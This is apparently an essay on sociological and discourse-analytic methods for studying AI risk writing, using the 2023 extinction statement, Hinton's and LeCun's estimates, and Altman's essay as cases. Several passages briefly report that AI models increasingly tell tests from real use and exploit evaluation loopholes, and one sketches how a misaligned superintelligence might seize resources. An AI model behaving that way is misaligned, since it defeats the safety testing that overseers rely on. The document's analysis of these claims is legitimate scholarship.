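# Sociological and discourse-analytic methods for studying AI risk writing

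## What it means to study AI risk writing as a social product

AI risk writing includes texts of every genre, from forum posts to books, in which people argue about, forecast or try to manage serious dangers from artificial intelligence. Much of it concerns existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Sociologists and discourse analysts usually start by asking who wrote a text, how it persuades people, which communities sustain its ideas, and what changes in politics as a result, whereas most readers want to know whether its claims are true.

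The *Statement on AI Risk* is only one sentence long, but it is enough to separate the two inquiries. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published it on 30 May 2023. Its signatories want reducing the risk of human extinction from AI to be a "global priority", alongside work against pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers to whole societies. In the New York Times article *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, Roose (2023) reported that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed, including the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

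### Two lists of questions

To judge whether the signatories are right, a reader has to ask whether AI could cause human extinction, how it could do so, how likely that is, and what the evidence is. The sentence itself contains no mechanism, probability or date.

The argument has to come from elsewhere, and David Krueger, a machine learning professor at the University of Montreal who says he initiated the statement, gave one version to a Canadian parliamentary committee. He argued that companies are trying to build systems that outdo people at everything. In his account, engineers grow these systems through training instead of designing them part by part, so nobody understands how they work. Existing tests can reveal that a system is dangerous but cannot show that it is safe. Developers can instil goals only approximately, and a small error might lead a superintelligent system to pursue its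 own ends by taking the resources people need to survive. A sceptic can dispute any of these steps, for instance by asking why a small error should have so large an effect.

Evidence about existing systems also bears on the steps, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) collect it in the second *International AI Safety Report*. They describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments, in which acting early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed.

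The other list of questions is about the same sentence as something particular people did on a particular day. Who signed it, and who did not? Why does it mention pandemics and nuclear war? Whom were the signatories addressing, and what did they want done?

The Center for AI Safety's web page sorts the signatories into "AI Scientists" and "Other Notable Figures". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, both chief executives, are listed as scientists. Sam Altman of OpenAI is listed as a notable figure, and so is Martin Hellman, who has a Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. The "AI Scientists" heading encourages readers to see two company heads as scientific witnesses, though the labels are defensible because both men have had research careers and the page also gives their job titles. It also matters who did not sign, and in the center's *AI Extinction Statement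 Press Release* (2023) the organisers themselves pointed out that leaders from Meta had not.

Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, explained the choice of comparison in the press release, observing that pandemics were not on the public's radar before COVID-19 and that the world had managed to cooperate on nuclear risk. Governments already accept responsibility for dealing with both dangers. The sentence does not mention climate change, although climate scientists signed it. The signatories were ranking priorities, so a person could consistently agree with them and still reject the press release's headline, "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War", which compares the dangers themselves.

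The phrase "global priority" suggests an audience of governments, but the center also wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts took the danger seriously, an aim that concerns the experts themselves. Krueger recalls that extinction was a taboo topic and that researchers feared losing their careers if they raised it. Hendrycks told Roose that the letter was a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced their worries only in private. The announcement on the forum LessWrong, *Statement on AI Extinction*, expressed the hope of moving the subject further into the Overton window, the range of opinions that people can voice in public without being dismissed.

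The signatories asked for no specific action, and this was deliberate. Hendrycks told Roose that the statement was kept short to unite experts who disagreed about particular risks and remedies, and that a menu of 30 interventions "dilutes the message". Its vagueness therefore made it easy to sign, but also makes it nearly useless as an argument.

Motive is harder to infer from the text. On the day the statement was released, the Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) raised the question of whether it was a marketing ploy. A signature is also an unreliable measure of belief. *Why They're Worried* (2023) surveyed the earliest signatories of another open letter from that spring, found a wide range of reasons for signing, and rejected the idea that everyone had agreed with every line. A one-sentence statement leaves less room for private reservations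 than a full letter, but its signatories could still have some.

### The basic concepts

Science and technology studies (STS) is the social study of how people make, accept and use scientific knowledge and technology. *What is STS?*, from the Harvard Program on Science, Technology and Society, describes a field that combines two kinds of research. One is on science as an institution, including what makes a scientific fact credible. The other is on the effects and control of technology, including how societies should measure risks and who should take part in technical decisions. AI risk writing falls under both, because its authors claim expert knowledge of the future and want that knowledge to steer regulation.

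Jørgensen and Phillips (2002), in *Discourse Analysis as Theory and Method*, start by defining a discourse as a particular way of talking about and making sense of the world, or some part of it. Beyond vocabulary, a discourse determines what people can sensibly say about a subject and who counts as qualified to say it. For example, writers on AI risk often exchange personal probabilities of catastrophe, which they call p(doom). Anyone who gives a number has already accepted that the question is one of probability and that individual estimates are worth having.

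The term "social construction" causes more trouble. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Naturalistic Approaches to Social Construction* (2008), the core idea is that something owes its existence or character to social rather than natural factors, and people usually make the claim to show that things could have been otherwise. Hacking (1999), in *The Social Construction of What?*, advises readers to ask what exactly is supposed to be constructed. One of his examples is a book on the social construction of women refugees. Its subject is the classification of "the woman refugee" as a kind of person, which lawyers, officials, activists and social workers put together and which then affects who may stay in Canada. The book's point is not that social events drive women from their homes, which everybody already knows. Hacking concludes that people who talk about the construction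 of X very often mean the idea of X, along with the institutions around it.

The same distinction applies to AI. Nobody disputes that any danger from AI systems has a human origin in the sense that engineers build them. The debatable claim is that people also created the category, by coming to treat "extinction risk from AI" as a single hazard with its own institutes, letters and experts when they might have filed the same worries under product safety or arms control. Krueger's recollection of a taboo suggests how recently the category became respectable, and the 2023 statement helped make it so.

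Studying a claim about AI risk as a social product does not imply that the claim is false. Feindt and Oels (2005), in *Does Discourse Matter?*, make the same point about environmental problems. They call these problems socially constructed because people can articulate them only with expert concepts, research practices and instruments. Global resource scarcity, for instance, became an issue only after researchers began to use computer models. Feindt and Oels do not deny that floods, illnesses and species loss occur, only that these events have one authoritative interpretation. Hacking, in *Taking Bad Arguments Seriously*, says something similar about schizophrenia: critics who hold that psychiatry and society shape its symptoms do not claim that the patients are well.

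The parallel with the environment is limited. Floods have happened, but extinction by AI has not, so everyone in the AI dispute has to work from arguments, forecasts and the behaviour of present systems. Their conclusions therefore depend more on interpretation. That is a reason to examine the interpretation closely, but it does not determine what the examination will find.

Constructionist authors often also aim to do what Hacking, borrowing from the sociologist Karl Mannheim, calls unmasking. They show what function an idea serves, rather than trying to refute it, in the hope that it will lose its authority. Readers may then defer less to the people who hold the idea, even though the facts have not changed.

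Some discourse analysts go further than Hacking would. According to Jørgensen and Phillips, the approaches they teach assume that knowledge should not count as objective truth, since people reach reality only through their own categories. Other scholars follow the symmetry principle, a rule of method that calls for explaining beliefs held true and beliefs held false by the same kinds of cause. There is also a real worry on the opposite side, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry acknowledges. If people's beliefs are determined by something other than how the world is, we may have less confidence that those beliefs track the world. A claim's social origin might therefore weaken the support for it without showing it to be wrong.

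The last concept, performativity, comes from the philosopher J. L. Austin, who noticed that people do things by speaking. Ortmann's *But what is ‘Performativity of Science’?* sets out Austin's distinctions. A locutionary act is the uttering of meaningful words. An illocutionary act is what the speaker does, by convention, in uttering them, such as betting or warning. A perlocutionary act is the effect on other people. In May 2023 the signatories signed a sentence about priorities (locution), and by signing they endorsed it and warned the public (illocution). One of the effects was that the president of the European Commission echoed the sentence in a speech that September (perlocution).

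Sociologists of economics later extended the term "performativity". Ortmann's main example is Donald MacKenzie and Yuval Millo's study of the Black-Scholes-Merton model, a formula for pricing options. Traders began using it in the 1970s, and for a time market prices moved closer to what the formula predicted. Performativity in this narrower sense is the capacity of a statement to help bring about what it describes. Much of science lacks this capacity. For example, Pluto itself did not change when astronomers reclassified it.

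Ortmann uses "reflexive" for any case in which a statement affects what it describes and so becomes more or less true. A warning of AI catastrophe could make the catastrophe less likely if governments respond with effective controls, or more likely if rival companies conclude that superhuman systems are within reach and speed up their work.

Mäki (2013), in *Performativity*, objects to stretching the term this way. Saying "I apologise" is itself an apology, whereas a theory changes a market only through a long causal chain of people who learn it, argue about it and use it. An analyst who calls a text performative therefore still has to trace that chain. Mäki also points out that a theory can shape its target and still be true of it. His complaint about loose usage applies to some work on AI. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, describe doomsday scenarios as "highly performative"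 and compare them with hypes that catch media attention, which is an effect but falls far short of making the scenarios come true.

### The texts, and why they matter now

Analysts return to a fairly small set of texts. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom makes a philosophical case that a machine far cleverer than people could escape their control. The pause letter of March 2023, organised by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, called for a six-month halt to the development of the largest models. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), a series of essays, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner treats the approach of superintelligence as a matter of national security. *AI 2027* (2025) is a date-by-date scenario of a race to automate AI research. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares present the most pessimistic view to general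 readers. The texts also include chief executives' essays on the promise and danger of what their companies are building, and safety documents in which companies describe how they plan to manage risks as their models improve. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated such a document in 2025.

Both kinds of question have become more urgent in 2026. In February Bengio and colleagues reported that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. Bostrom's first readers did not have this evidence. Later in the year Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic, saying that it and OpenAI, his previous employer, were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic researcher, put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade above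 10 per cent. In October the science writer Philip Ball complained in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that journalists had shown little interest in where such claims came from and had assumed that the people building AI must know best. Ball thinks the real counter-argument concerns the framing rather than the numbers, which makes his critique an example of what Hacking calls unmasking. If Ball is right about the industry's influence over the debate, Hubinger's estimate deserves less deference than it got, but it does not follow that the true figure is lower.

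### Which evidence answers which question

Disputes like this one often go wrong because people answer a question with the wrong kind of evidence. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) is a close reading of three manifesto-type works as sociotechnical imaginaries, which are shared, institutionally backed visions of a future reached through technology. Among other things, it compares how much room each work leaves for human action, which close reading can establish. Its larger claim, that such visions constrain governments, also needs evidence from policymaking.

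*Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) combines large-scale text analysis with interviews, a sensible pairing because counting themes reveals little about how people use them. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) divides the familiar charge that talk of extinction distracts from present harms into two questions, whether each alleged effect occurs and whether the talk caused it. It concludes that technology executives probably owe their prominence to power and resources they already had, which close reading alone could not have established.

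The table lists six kinds of evidence and a question that each can answer. None of these kinds of evidence can show by itself how likely extinction is.

| Kind of evidence | Question it can answer | The same question about the 2023 statement |
|---|---|---|
| Close reading | How does the wording present the danger and the remedy? | Why name pandemics and nuclear war but not climate change? |
| Speech-act analysis | What do people do in issuing or signing the text? | Does a signature amount to a warning, an endorsement or a request for regulation? |
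| Community study | Who writes and circulates such texts, and what norms do they share? | How did the sentence travel from a few professors into the laboratories? |
| Counting | How common is a theme or a source, and is it spreading? | Did newspapers mention extinction more often after May 2023? |
| Experiment | Does exposure to the text change what readers think? | Do people worry more after reading the sentence, or after seeing the names? |
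| Policy tracing | Did the text's wording or proposals reach officials, and by what route? | Who carried the phrase into government speeches? |

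## Why some sociologists set the question of truth aside

People tend to explain beliefs they think are correct by citing the evidence, and beliefs they think are mistaken by looking for a motive or a bad influence. The philosopher Larry Laudan defended something close to this habit as a rule of method. Freedman (2005), in *Naturalized epistemology, or what the Strong Programme can't explain*, quotes his "arationality assumption" of 1977, under which sociologists may explain a belief only when its rational merits cannot explain it. A scholar who followed this rule and thought the 2023 extinction statement well founded would explain the signatures by the arguments and have sociologists study the people who refused to sign. A scholar who thought the statement baseless would have them study the signatories.

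### The strong programme

David Bloor rejected this division of labour in *Knowledge and Social Imagery* (1976). He had studied mathematics, philosophy and experimental psychology before joining the Science Studies Unit at the University of Edinburgh, and he proposed a "strong programme" for the sociology of knowledge with four tenets:

- Causality: the sociologist looks for the conditions, social and otherwise, that lead people to a belief.
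- Impartiality: true and false beliefs, rational and irrational ones, successes and failures all need an explanation.
- Symmetry: the same types of cause should explain the beliefs on both sides of each of those divisions.
- Reflexivity: sociologists must be able to explain their own findings in the same way.

Lynch (2017) points out in *STS, symmetry and post-truth* that scholars often confuse impartiality with symmetry. Impartiality requires sociologists to explain true beliefs as well as false ones, and symmetry requires them to use the same kinds of explanation for both. A sociologist who explained every true belief by evidence and every false one by self-interest would be impartial but not symmetrical.

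Bloor calls himself a relativist, and in *Interview with David Bloor* (Briatte, 2007) he explains that he means no knowledge is absolute, since scientific theories are partial and open to revision. Critics have often taken him to hold that all beliefs are equally valid. He replies that he asked for equal curiosity about true and false beliefs, and that the symmetry principle would make no sense unless some beliefs were true and others false. He also calls it "completely indefensible" to read the strong programme as claiming that evidence does not influence scientists. Lynch similarly describes symmetry as a limit on what may enter an explanation. Analysts can keep their own convictions about a dispute as long as they do not use them to explain why people took the sides they did.

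Sociologists who study AI risk have a practical reason to accept that limit. Nobody yet knows whether advanced AI will cause a catastrophe, so nobody can check an explanation like "she believes it because it is true". Even if the claim is true, its truth does not explain why one researcher accepted it in 2014 and a colleague with the same information did not.

### A high and a low estimate

Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yoshua Bengio for their work on neural networks. In December 2024 Hinton told BBC radio that the chance of AI wiping out humanity within thirty years was 10 to 20 per cent. LeCun has put the risk below 0.01 per cent, lower than the risk from an asteroid. Their estimates therefore differ by a factor of a thousand or more.

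Supporters of Hinton and LeCun can each explain their own man's view by what he knows and the other's by his interests or feelings. Hinton's supporters can say that he saw what language models could do, while LeCun drew a salary from Meta. LeCun's can say that he understands the limits of language models, while Hinton feels remorse about his life's work. An analyst who follows Bloor has to ask the same questions about both men: how they trained, whom they work with, what their careers reward, and what evidence they have seen.

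Training explains very little here, because LeCun was a postdoctoral researcher in Hinton's group in Toronto. Their later careers and professional contacts differ more. Hinton's former student Ilya Sutskever co-founded OpenAI and became preoccupied with controlling superintelligence. Hinton left Google in 2023, saying he wanted to speak about the dangers without having to consider the effect on the company. LeCun spent twelve years at Meta, where he championed releasing models openly, which strict controls on AI would threaten.

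The two men also give weight to different evidence. Hinton was struck by language models that could explain why a joke is funny, and by how easily digital copies of a model can share what they learn. LeCun emphasises that such models plan badly and have a poor grasp of the physical world. An explanation of each man's position should include these observations as well as his career.

Comparing the two cases also helps rule out bad explanations. An analyst might claim that working for an AI company leads people to play down the danger. This fits LeCun but not Evan Hubinger, who works for Anthropic and whose estimate is far higher than LeCun's. The opposite claim, that companies encourage talk of extinction because it makes their products sound powerful, fits Hubinger but not LeCun. An analyst could defend either claim by arguing that different companies profit from different beliefs, but would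 then have to show this for each company.

### How scientists explain each other's mistakes

The British sociologists Nigel Gilbert and Michael Mulkay found the same uneven pattern among biochemists. For *Opening Pandora's Box* (1984), they studied the field that investigates how cells make their main energy-carrying molecule. Biochemists in the field had argued for years over a theory that won Peter Mitchell the Nobel Prize in 1978. Gilbert and Mulkay recorded long interviews with 34 researchers and collected their scientific papers and some of their letters to each other, so that they could compare how the same people described the same events in different settings.

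They found two ways of talking, which they called repertoires. In the "empiricist repertoire", which dominates published papers, conclusions follow from the data and the scientist is hardly mentioned. In the "contingent repertoire", common in interviews, beliefs depend on personality, rivalry, friendship, skill or stubbornness. When the biochemists discussed a disagreement, they described their own position in empiricist terms and used the contingent repertoire to explain how their rivals had gone wrong. Because they disagreed about who was right, one interviewee might say that a scientist had been led by experiments, while another said that the same scientist was blinded by prejudice. Speakers who noticed the tension usually resolved it by saying that the truth would come out in the end.

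Gilbert and Mulkay concluded that if scientists' accounts of why people believe things vary with the setting and the speaker's own position, a sociologist cannot simply collect the accounts and infer the real causes from them. That conclusion, which is awkward for Bloor as well as for Laudan, led them to study the accounts themselves. On this view, Hinton's report that language models changed his mind is an account in the empiricist repertoire, and he may well have given it sincerely. An analyst who wants to treat it as a cause needs other evidence, such as what Hinton wrote at the time.

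The finding concerns only how people talk, so a biochemist who blames a rival's error on stubbornness may still be right. The biochemists could also repeat an experiment. Nobody can do that with a forecast of extinction, so people in disputes over AI risk probably have more room to explain their opponents' views by their motives.

### Claims-making and ontological gerrymandering

Sociologists of social problems reached a similar position by another route. Textbooks in that field usually took a problem such as crime or drug use as given and discussed remedies. In *Constructing Social Problems* (1977), Malcolm Spector and John Kitsuse proposed instead to study how people make claims about conditions they find objectionable. Sociologists would treat the condition as "putative", meaning supposed, and would not rule on whether it exists. A sociologist taking this approach could study who signed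 the 2023 statement and whom they were addressing.

Marijuana was one of their examples. Attitudes and laws changed over several decades, but they argued that the drug itself did not, so the cause of the change had to lie in society. In 1985 Steve Woolgar and Dorothy Pawluch examined this kind of argument and found that an author who uses it has to state as fact that the condition stayed the same. The sociologist analyses the claims of doctors, police and campaigners but exempts his or her own claim about the drug. Woolgar and Pawluch called this ontological gerrymandering, after the practice of redrawing electoral boundaries to suit one party, because the author treats some claims as socially constructed and others as fact, and draws the line wherever it suits the argument. *The Constructionist as Claims-Maker?* (Puddephatt, 2021) describes their analysis in detail.

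The exempt claim can also be false. Puddephatt observes that growers have since made marijuana stronger. He also raises a subtler problem with Stephen Pfohl's 1977 study of child abuse, which Woolgar and Pawluch had criticised too. Pfohl argued that adults had always beaten children, and that the category "child abuse" appeared only when certain medical specialists, including paediatric radiologists, had an interest in promoting it. But the radiologists also had X-rays, which showed lasting injuries that nobody had been able to see before.

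An imaginary article on AI policy shows how the same thing can happen with AI risk writing. Its author notes that when Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, governments ignored the idea that AI might kill everyone, but that by 2023 they were discussing it at summits. The author argues that nothing had happened in between to show that machines could do such a thing. The author concludes that wealthy donors, a few nonprofits and some company executives must have constructed extinction risk, and that it now distracts the public from real harms such as biased software.

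The argument depends mostly on the claim that nothing relevant had changed, which is weaker here than it was for marijuana because AI systems improved greatly between 2014 and 2023. The author may reply that a better chatbot is no closer to exterminating people, but the two sides dispute exactly that, and a history of donors and nonprofits cannot settle it. Test results that expose unexpected behaviour in AI models may also serve the same role as Pfohl's X-rays, in which case the new alarm is partly a response to new evidence, whoever promoted it.

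The author then treats biased software as a plain fact, although people had to make claims about that too. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported on COMPAS, a program that American courts used to predict reoffending. Among defendants who did not go on to reoffend, the program had wrongly marked black defendants as high-risk almost twice as often as white ones. The company behind it replied that a given score was equally accurate for both groups. Both sides had their figures roughly right but used different definitions of fairness. Journalists, statisticians and campaigners turned such findings into the public problem of "algorithmic bias", much as the Center for AI Safety and its signatories made the risk of extinction a public problem.

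None of this makes the harm to those defendants less real. A believer in extinction risk could write the reverse of the article, tracing talk of bias to the careers of academics and activists while taking the coming catastrophe for granted. In both versions, the author would apply the word "constructed" to the problem they already doubted. If either author then concluded that this problem was unreal because of who had promoted it, they would commit the genetic fallacy, which is judging a claim by its origin alone.

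Strong programme explanations are open to the same charge. In *The Value of Strident Agnosticism* (2022), Woolgar recalls that his first target, in 1981, was the Edinburgh school's use of social interests. Bloor and his colleagues treated scientific knowledge as a construction but took the interests that explained it as given. The comparison of Hinton and LeCun has this weakness too, since it assumes that Meta's interests were obvious and that LeCun shared them.

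### Three ways to respond

By 2022 the 1985 paper had 935 citations, and many of those who cited it had tried to repair the fault. Woolgar thinks they were wrong to try. Analysts are always sceptical about some things and not others, so he regards gerrymandering as unavoidable. He recommends "strident agnosticism", a determined refusal to accept any established definition of a problem, so that other ways of seeing it stay open. He describes it as an aspiration and a sensibility, and insists that it is riskier than sitting on the fence. Applied to AI, it would mean questioning "extinction risk", "present harms" and "hype" equally, including whichever the analyst finds most natural.

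That attitude is useful at the start of a study, when an analyst has to notice which terms the participants take for granted, but it is harder to see how anyone could keep it to the end. Puddephatt shows this with an article on "Stockholm syndrome" that Pawluch herself co-wrote. She and her colleagues took no position on whether captives really bond irrationally with their captors. But they made claims about the world at each step when they tracked the spread of the phrase through newspaper databases, produced charts, and concluded that people use it to dismiss views they cannot understand.

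Puddephatt also asks why sociologists should trust their knowledge of people's claims more than their knowledge of conditions. They learn what someone thinks from a recording or a transcript, and such evidence can mislead them just as crime statistics can. He draws on the American pragmatist George Herbert Mead to conclude that sociologists should admit to making claims of their own and revise them when the evidence goes against them. They should be agnostic only where a matter is really in dispute. His model is a study of earthquakes in Texas. Everyone agreed that oil companies were fracking more and that earthquakes had become more frequent, so the sociologist accepted both facts and suspended judgement only on whether the fracking had caused the earthquakes.

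A sociologist of AI risk writing who followed this advice could accept that models have improved, that courts have used flawed software and that particular people signed particular letters, while remaining agnostic about the probability of extinction. The imaginary article would then need only modest changes. Its author could justify treating biased software and extinction differently by stating that the software has already injured people and that researchers disagree deeply about extinction. This is the most workable of the available answers, although it depends on being able to tell a real dispute from a manufactured one.

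Disputes can also develop unexpectedly. Puddephatt cites Harry Collins's study of the physicist Joseph Weber, who claimed around 1970 to have detected gravitational waves and lost his credibility after others failed to find them. In 2016 another team announced that it had detected them. This did not vindicate Weber, because his instruments were far too insensitive, but sociologists in the 1970s would have been rash to write that gravitational waves could not be detected.

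The third response comes from Hacking, who asks what exactly is supposed to be constructed. The imaginary article shifts between ideas and events, because its author cites evidence about an idea and the institutions around it to call extinction risk constructed, but evidence about events to call biased software real. Events naturally seem more solid than an idea. But the idea of biased software has a social history too, just as the idea of extinction risk does, and for both there is a further question about what AI systems do or will do.

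Hacking thinks a person can be a constructionist about one thing without being one about everything, and so can hold that brotherhood is a construct and that youth homelessness is real enough. He also separates three theses that authors tend to conflate: that something need not have existed or need not be as it is, that it is bad as it is, and that people would be better off without it. A history of the extinction category can support the first. The other two require an argument about the consequences of worrying about extinction, and anyone who makes it has to consider how likely extinction is.

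Finally, Hacking observes that calling something constructed is useful only if people take it for granted. Nobody writes a book on the social construction of the Federal Reserve, because everyone knows that people set it up. But a book on the construction of the idea of "the economy" could surprise readers, because the idea now seems natural to them, though it rarely appeared on front pages forty years before Hacking wrote. The habit of giving a personal p(doom) is a promising subject by this test, at least among people who no longer find it odd.

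### Does symmetry leave out the evidence?

Laudan's main objection, as Feher (1996) sets it out, was that rational and irrational beliefs come about in different ways. For Laudan, a belief is rational if the person can give reasons for it and had those reasons before adopting it, so the reasons explain the belief. An irrational belief has no such reasons, so something else, perhaps a social cause, must explain it. The two kinds of belief therefore need different kinds of explanation, and the symmetry principle fails.

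Feher replies that almost nobody believes anything without a reason. She borrows the example of a man who thinks there are seven planets because there are seven virtues. He had this reason before he formed the belief. If that makes his belief rational, then practically every belief is rational and reasons explain them all, which is another kind of symmetry principle. If Laudan calls the belief irrational because the reason is a bad one, he is judging by present standards, and standards change. Kepler thought the Moon causes the tides. Galileo dismissed this view as occult, but later physicists sided with Kepler. On Laudan's view, the right kind of explanation for Kepler's belief would have changed long after his death, when the belief's reputation changed.

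The same difficulty would arise with *Superintelligence*. Bostrom had reached his conclusions by 2014. Evidence from 2026 may show whether he was right, but it cannot change how he reached them.

Freedman's objection is harder to answer, because she grants Bloor that standards of evidence have a social origin and vary between societies. But once people adopt such standards, they use them to sort their beliefs, and sometimes they hold a belief only because it meets the standard. Freedman doubts that this is the same type of cause as a grudge or a mind-altering drug. Bloor and his colleague Barry Barnes never classified causes, so their demand for the "same types" has no clear meaning.

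She is right about this, and it matters for AI risk. One person may spend months trying to refute the argument for catastrophe, fail, and raise her estimate. Another may pick up the same number from his housemates. An analyst who attributes both estimates to "social causes" misses the most interesting difference between them. But there are careful reasoners and followers of fashion among people with high estimates and among people with low ones. Freedman's criticism does not apply to a narrower rule, that analysts should not let their own opinion of AI risk decide whose beliefs they explain by reasoning and whose by social influence.

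### Does symmetry help those who deny sound science?

The other main objection is political. Bruno Latour, one of the founders of STS and co-author with Woolgar of *Laboratory Life* (1979), raised it in his essay *Why Has Critique Run out of Steam?* (2004). He had read about a memo in which a Republican strategist advised politicians to stress the lack of scientific certainty about global warming. Latour had spent years showing how much uncertainty and negotiation lie behind established facts. He had hoped to free people from claims that others treated as settled too early, and he now feared that he had given others a way to attack well-established facts.

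Latour also described a trick that resembles ontological gerrymandering, in which critics treat the things other people believe in as mere projections, then explain those people's behaviour by hard facts about economics, power or biology. They never apply both moves to the same object, least of all to one they care about. He wanted his colleagues to study how much work and how many people it takes to maintain a fact, and to add to it instead of either debunking it or giving up and simply defending it.

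Baker and Oreskes (2017) are more severe in *It's No Game*, where they argue that scholars turned symmetry from a method into a refusal to judge. They cite Steve Fuller, who defended teaching creationism in American science classes while claiming to be neutral about the science, and Sheila Jasanoff, who defended the use in court of research that one of the parties had commissioned for the lawsuit. They think such neutrality predictably benefits makers of lead paint, tobacco and fossil fuels, who can pay to create doubt while their victims cannot. They want scholars to say openly which claims are sound enough to act on, using tests such as agreement across a scientific community or several independent lines of evidence.

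Fuller accepts much of the description. In his reply, *What are You Playing At?* (2017), he endorses the "post-truth" idea that science is a game and says it has been a core tenet of STS from the start.

Lynch thinks that both sides have misread Bloor. Showing that a dispute could have ended differently does not imply that it should have, or that the losing side had the facts right. A historian can write a symmetrical history of climate science and still have complete confidence in the science. Lynch also asks for evidence that ideas from STS seminars influenced the people who manufacture controversies, and considers it "the height of hubris" for his field to claim the credit. This is a fair demand, and none of the critics has met it. The tobacco industry was paying for doubt decades before Bloor wrote. Still, Lynch concedes that if scholars do use symmetry to disparage established science,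 then misunderstanding is widespread in the field. The examples in Baker and Oreskes suggest that some scholars have used it this way.

The climate comparison applies only partly to AI. No estimate of the probability of extinction passes the tests that Baker and Oreskes propose, as the gap between Hinton's and LeCun's estimates shows, so an analyst who suspends judgement on that probability does not undermine settled science. But researchers can check narrower findings by experiment, such as Bengio and colleagues' finding that models distinguish tests from real use. A scholar who treated that finding as just another claim would give companies a reason to ignore it.

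Suspending judgement can also protect the powerful. In *Does Post-Truth Expand or Restrict Political Choice?*, William Lynch objects that the symmetry principle rules out the critique of ideology. An analyst who follows it could describe how an AI company writes about extinction, but could not call that writing self-serving and false. For this reason, some analysts of AI risk writing have given up neutrality altogether.

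## Close reading of company and campaign texts

Critical discourse analysts study the wording and structure of texts to connect them with institutions and power, and they do not claim to be neutral. Norman Fairclough, the British linguist who gave the method its best-known form, wanted it to help people struggling against domination. In *Critical Discourse Analysis and the Marketization of Public Discourse* (1993), he explains that the links between a text and the society around it are often opaque, even to the people who write and read it, and that this opacity helps those in power keep it.

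Fairclough compared job advertisements from two higher education institutions. In May 1992 the University of Newcastle upon Tyne advertised a lectureship by stating the field, salary and deadline. Sheffield City Polytechnic, advertising in the same newspaper, used the headline "Make an Impact on the Next Generation", addressed the reader as "you" and praised its own reputation. Fairclough connected the polytechnic's style with government pressure on higher education to behave like a business. Analysts of AI risk writing likewise connect small choices of wording to the situation of the organisation that made them.

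### The procedure

Fairclough treats any piece of language as three things at once: a text, an instance of people producing, distributing and interpreting texts, and a piece of wider social practice. In *Critical Discourse Analysis as a Research Tool*, Janks (1997) gives the analyst a task for each level, which is to describe the wording, interpret how people produced and received it, and explain it by social conditions. The analyst can start at any level, as long as they address all three and use each to help explain the others. Henderson notes in *A Faircloughian approach to CDA* that Fairclough called his own instructions "a guide not a blueprint", so two competent analysts may proceed quite differently.

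Janks chooses texts by starting with one, looking for patterns in it, and then seeking related texts that could confirm or disconfirm those patterns. Her demonstration uses a 1994 South African newspaper advertisement for a retirement policy that employers could buy for their domestic workers. She also recommends reading both with a text and against it, to understand it without submitting to it. Many scholars of AI texts especially need this advice because they start with a settled dislike of either the companies or the people predicting catastrophe.

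Janks uses a checklist of nine grammatical features to describe a text's wording. Studies of AI texts rely mainly on four kinds of evidence, which overlap with her list.

Janks studied agency, or who does what to whom, by listing every verb in the advertisement and sorting the verbs by participant. The employer speaks, shows and pays. The domestic worker mostly wonders, knows and worries, and the baby in the house sleeps and needs. These verbs give the worker a grammatical role similar to the baby's, even though she can nurse a sick child and cook for twelve. Janks thinks the copywriters slipped into a paternalistic way of talking about servants that was available to them, and she doubts that they planned it.

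Modality is the degree of certainty or obligation that a writer expresses through words such as "may", "will" and "must". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that campaigns to halt the development of superintelligence, writes that artificial superintelligence "will be able to destroy us". The machine is the agent in that clause, and the use of "will" instead of "might" presents its ability to destroy us as certain.

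Barkett (2026) observes in *The Compulsory Imaginary* that when Sam Altman of OpenAI writes of "the path to the Intelligence Age", the metaphor of a path implies that the destination existed before anyone decided to go there.

Omission is the hardest of the four to establish, because every text leaves out nearly everything. An analyst who calls an omission significant needs a reason to expect the missing content, such as a similar text that includes it.

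At the second level the analyst asks who wrote the text, for whom, in what genre, and what readers bring to it. Janks could not tell from the advertisement whether "you" meant the worker or the employer, but then found the bank's brochure for the same policy, which plainly addressed employers. At the third level she looked to the law, which had extended basic employment protection to South Africa's domestic workers only that year. She hypothesizes that this change gave the bank a new market and led its copywriters to mix the language of kindness to servants with the newer language of employment. She lists questions that would test this, such as when advertisements of this kind first appeared.

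### Three words from Sam Altman

A line from *The Intelligence Age*, one of the texts Barkett studied, illustrates the procedure. Altman published the essay, which is about a thousand words long, on 23 September 2024. His three-word explanation of how humanity had arrived at the edge of a new prosperity was "deep learning worked". Deep learning, the technique behind today's language models, trains many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data.

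In Altman's clause "deep learning worked", the subject is a technique and the verb is in the past tense, with no hedge such as "so far" or "appears to". The clause doesn't mention anyone investing, choosing or competing. Barkett concludes that Altman has turned a history of disputed research and enormous spending into a brute fact, like gravity. He attributes this partly to a "passive construction", but the clause is active. Its verb is intransitive, though, so it has no place for whoever made the technique work.

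Altman's next sentence complicates the reading. It expands the three words to fifteen and ends with "we dedicated increasing resources to it", which mentions both the spending that seemed to be missing and who did it. A weaker version of Barkett's point still holds, because "we" could mean OpenAI, the industry or humanity, and elsewhere in the essay Altman uses the word for the whole species.

At the level of production, the essay appeared on Altman's personal website and addressed the general public. It mixes popular history, prophecy and the report of a scientific result. The conventions of scientific reports could also explain why the essay's grammar leaves out the people who did the work. The biochemists whom Gilbert and Mulkay studied left themselves out of their write-ups too, although they were not writing for investors. An analyst could test the two explanations by comparing the essay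 with university researchers' accounts of the same history. If those researchers also write that deep learning worked, the wording probably comes more from scientific habit than from corporate interest.

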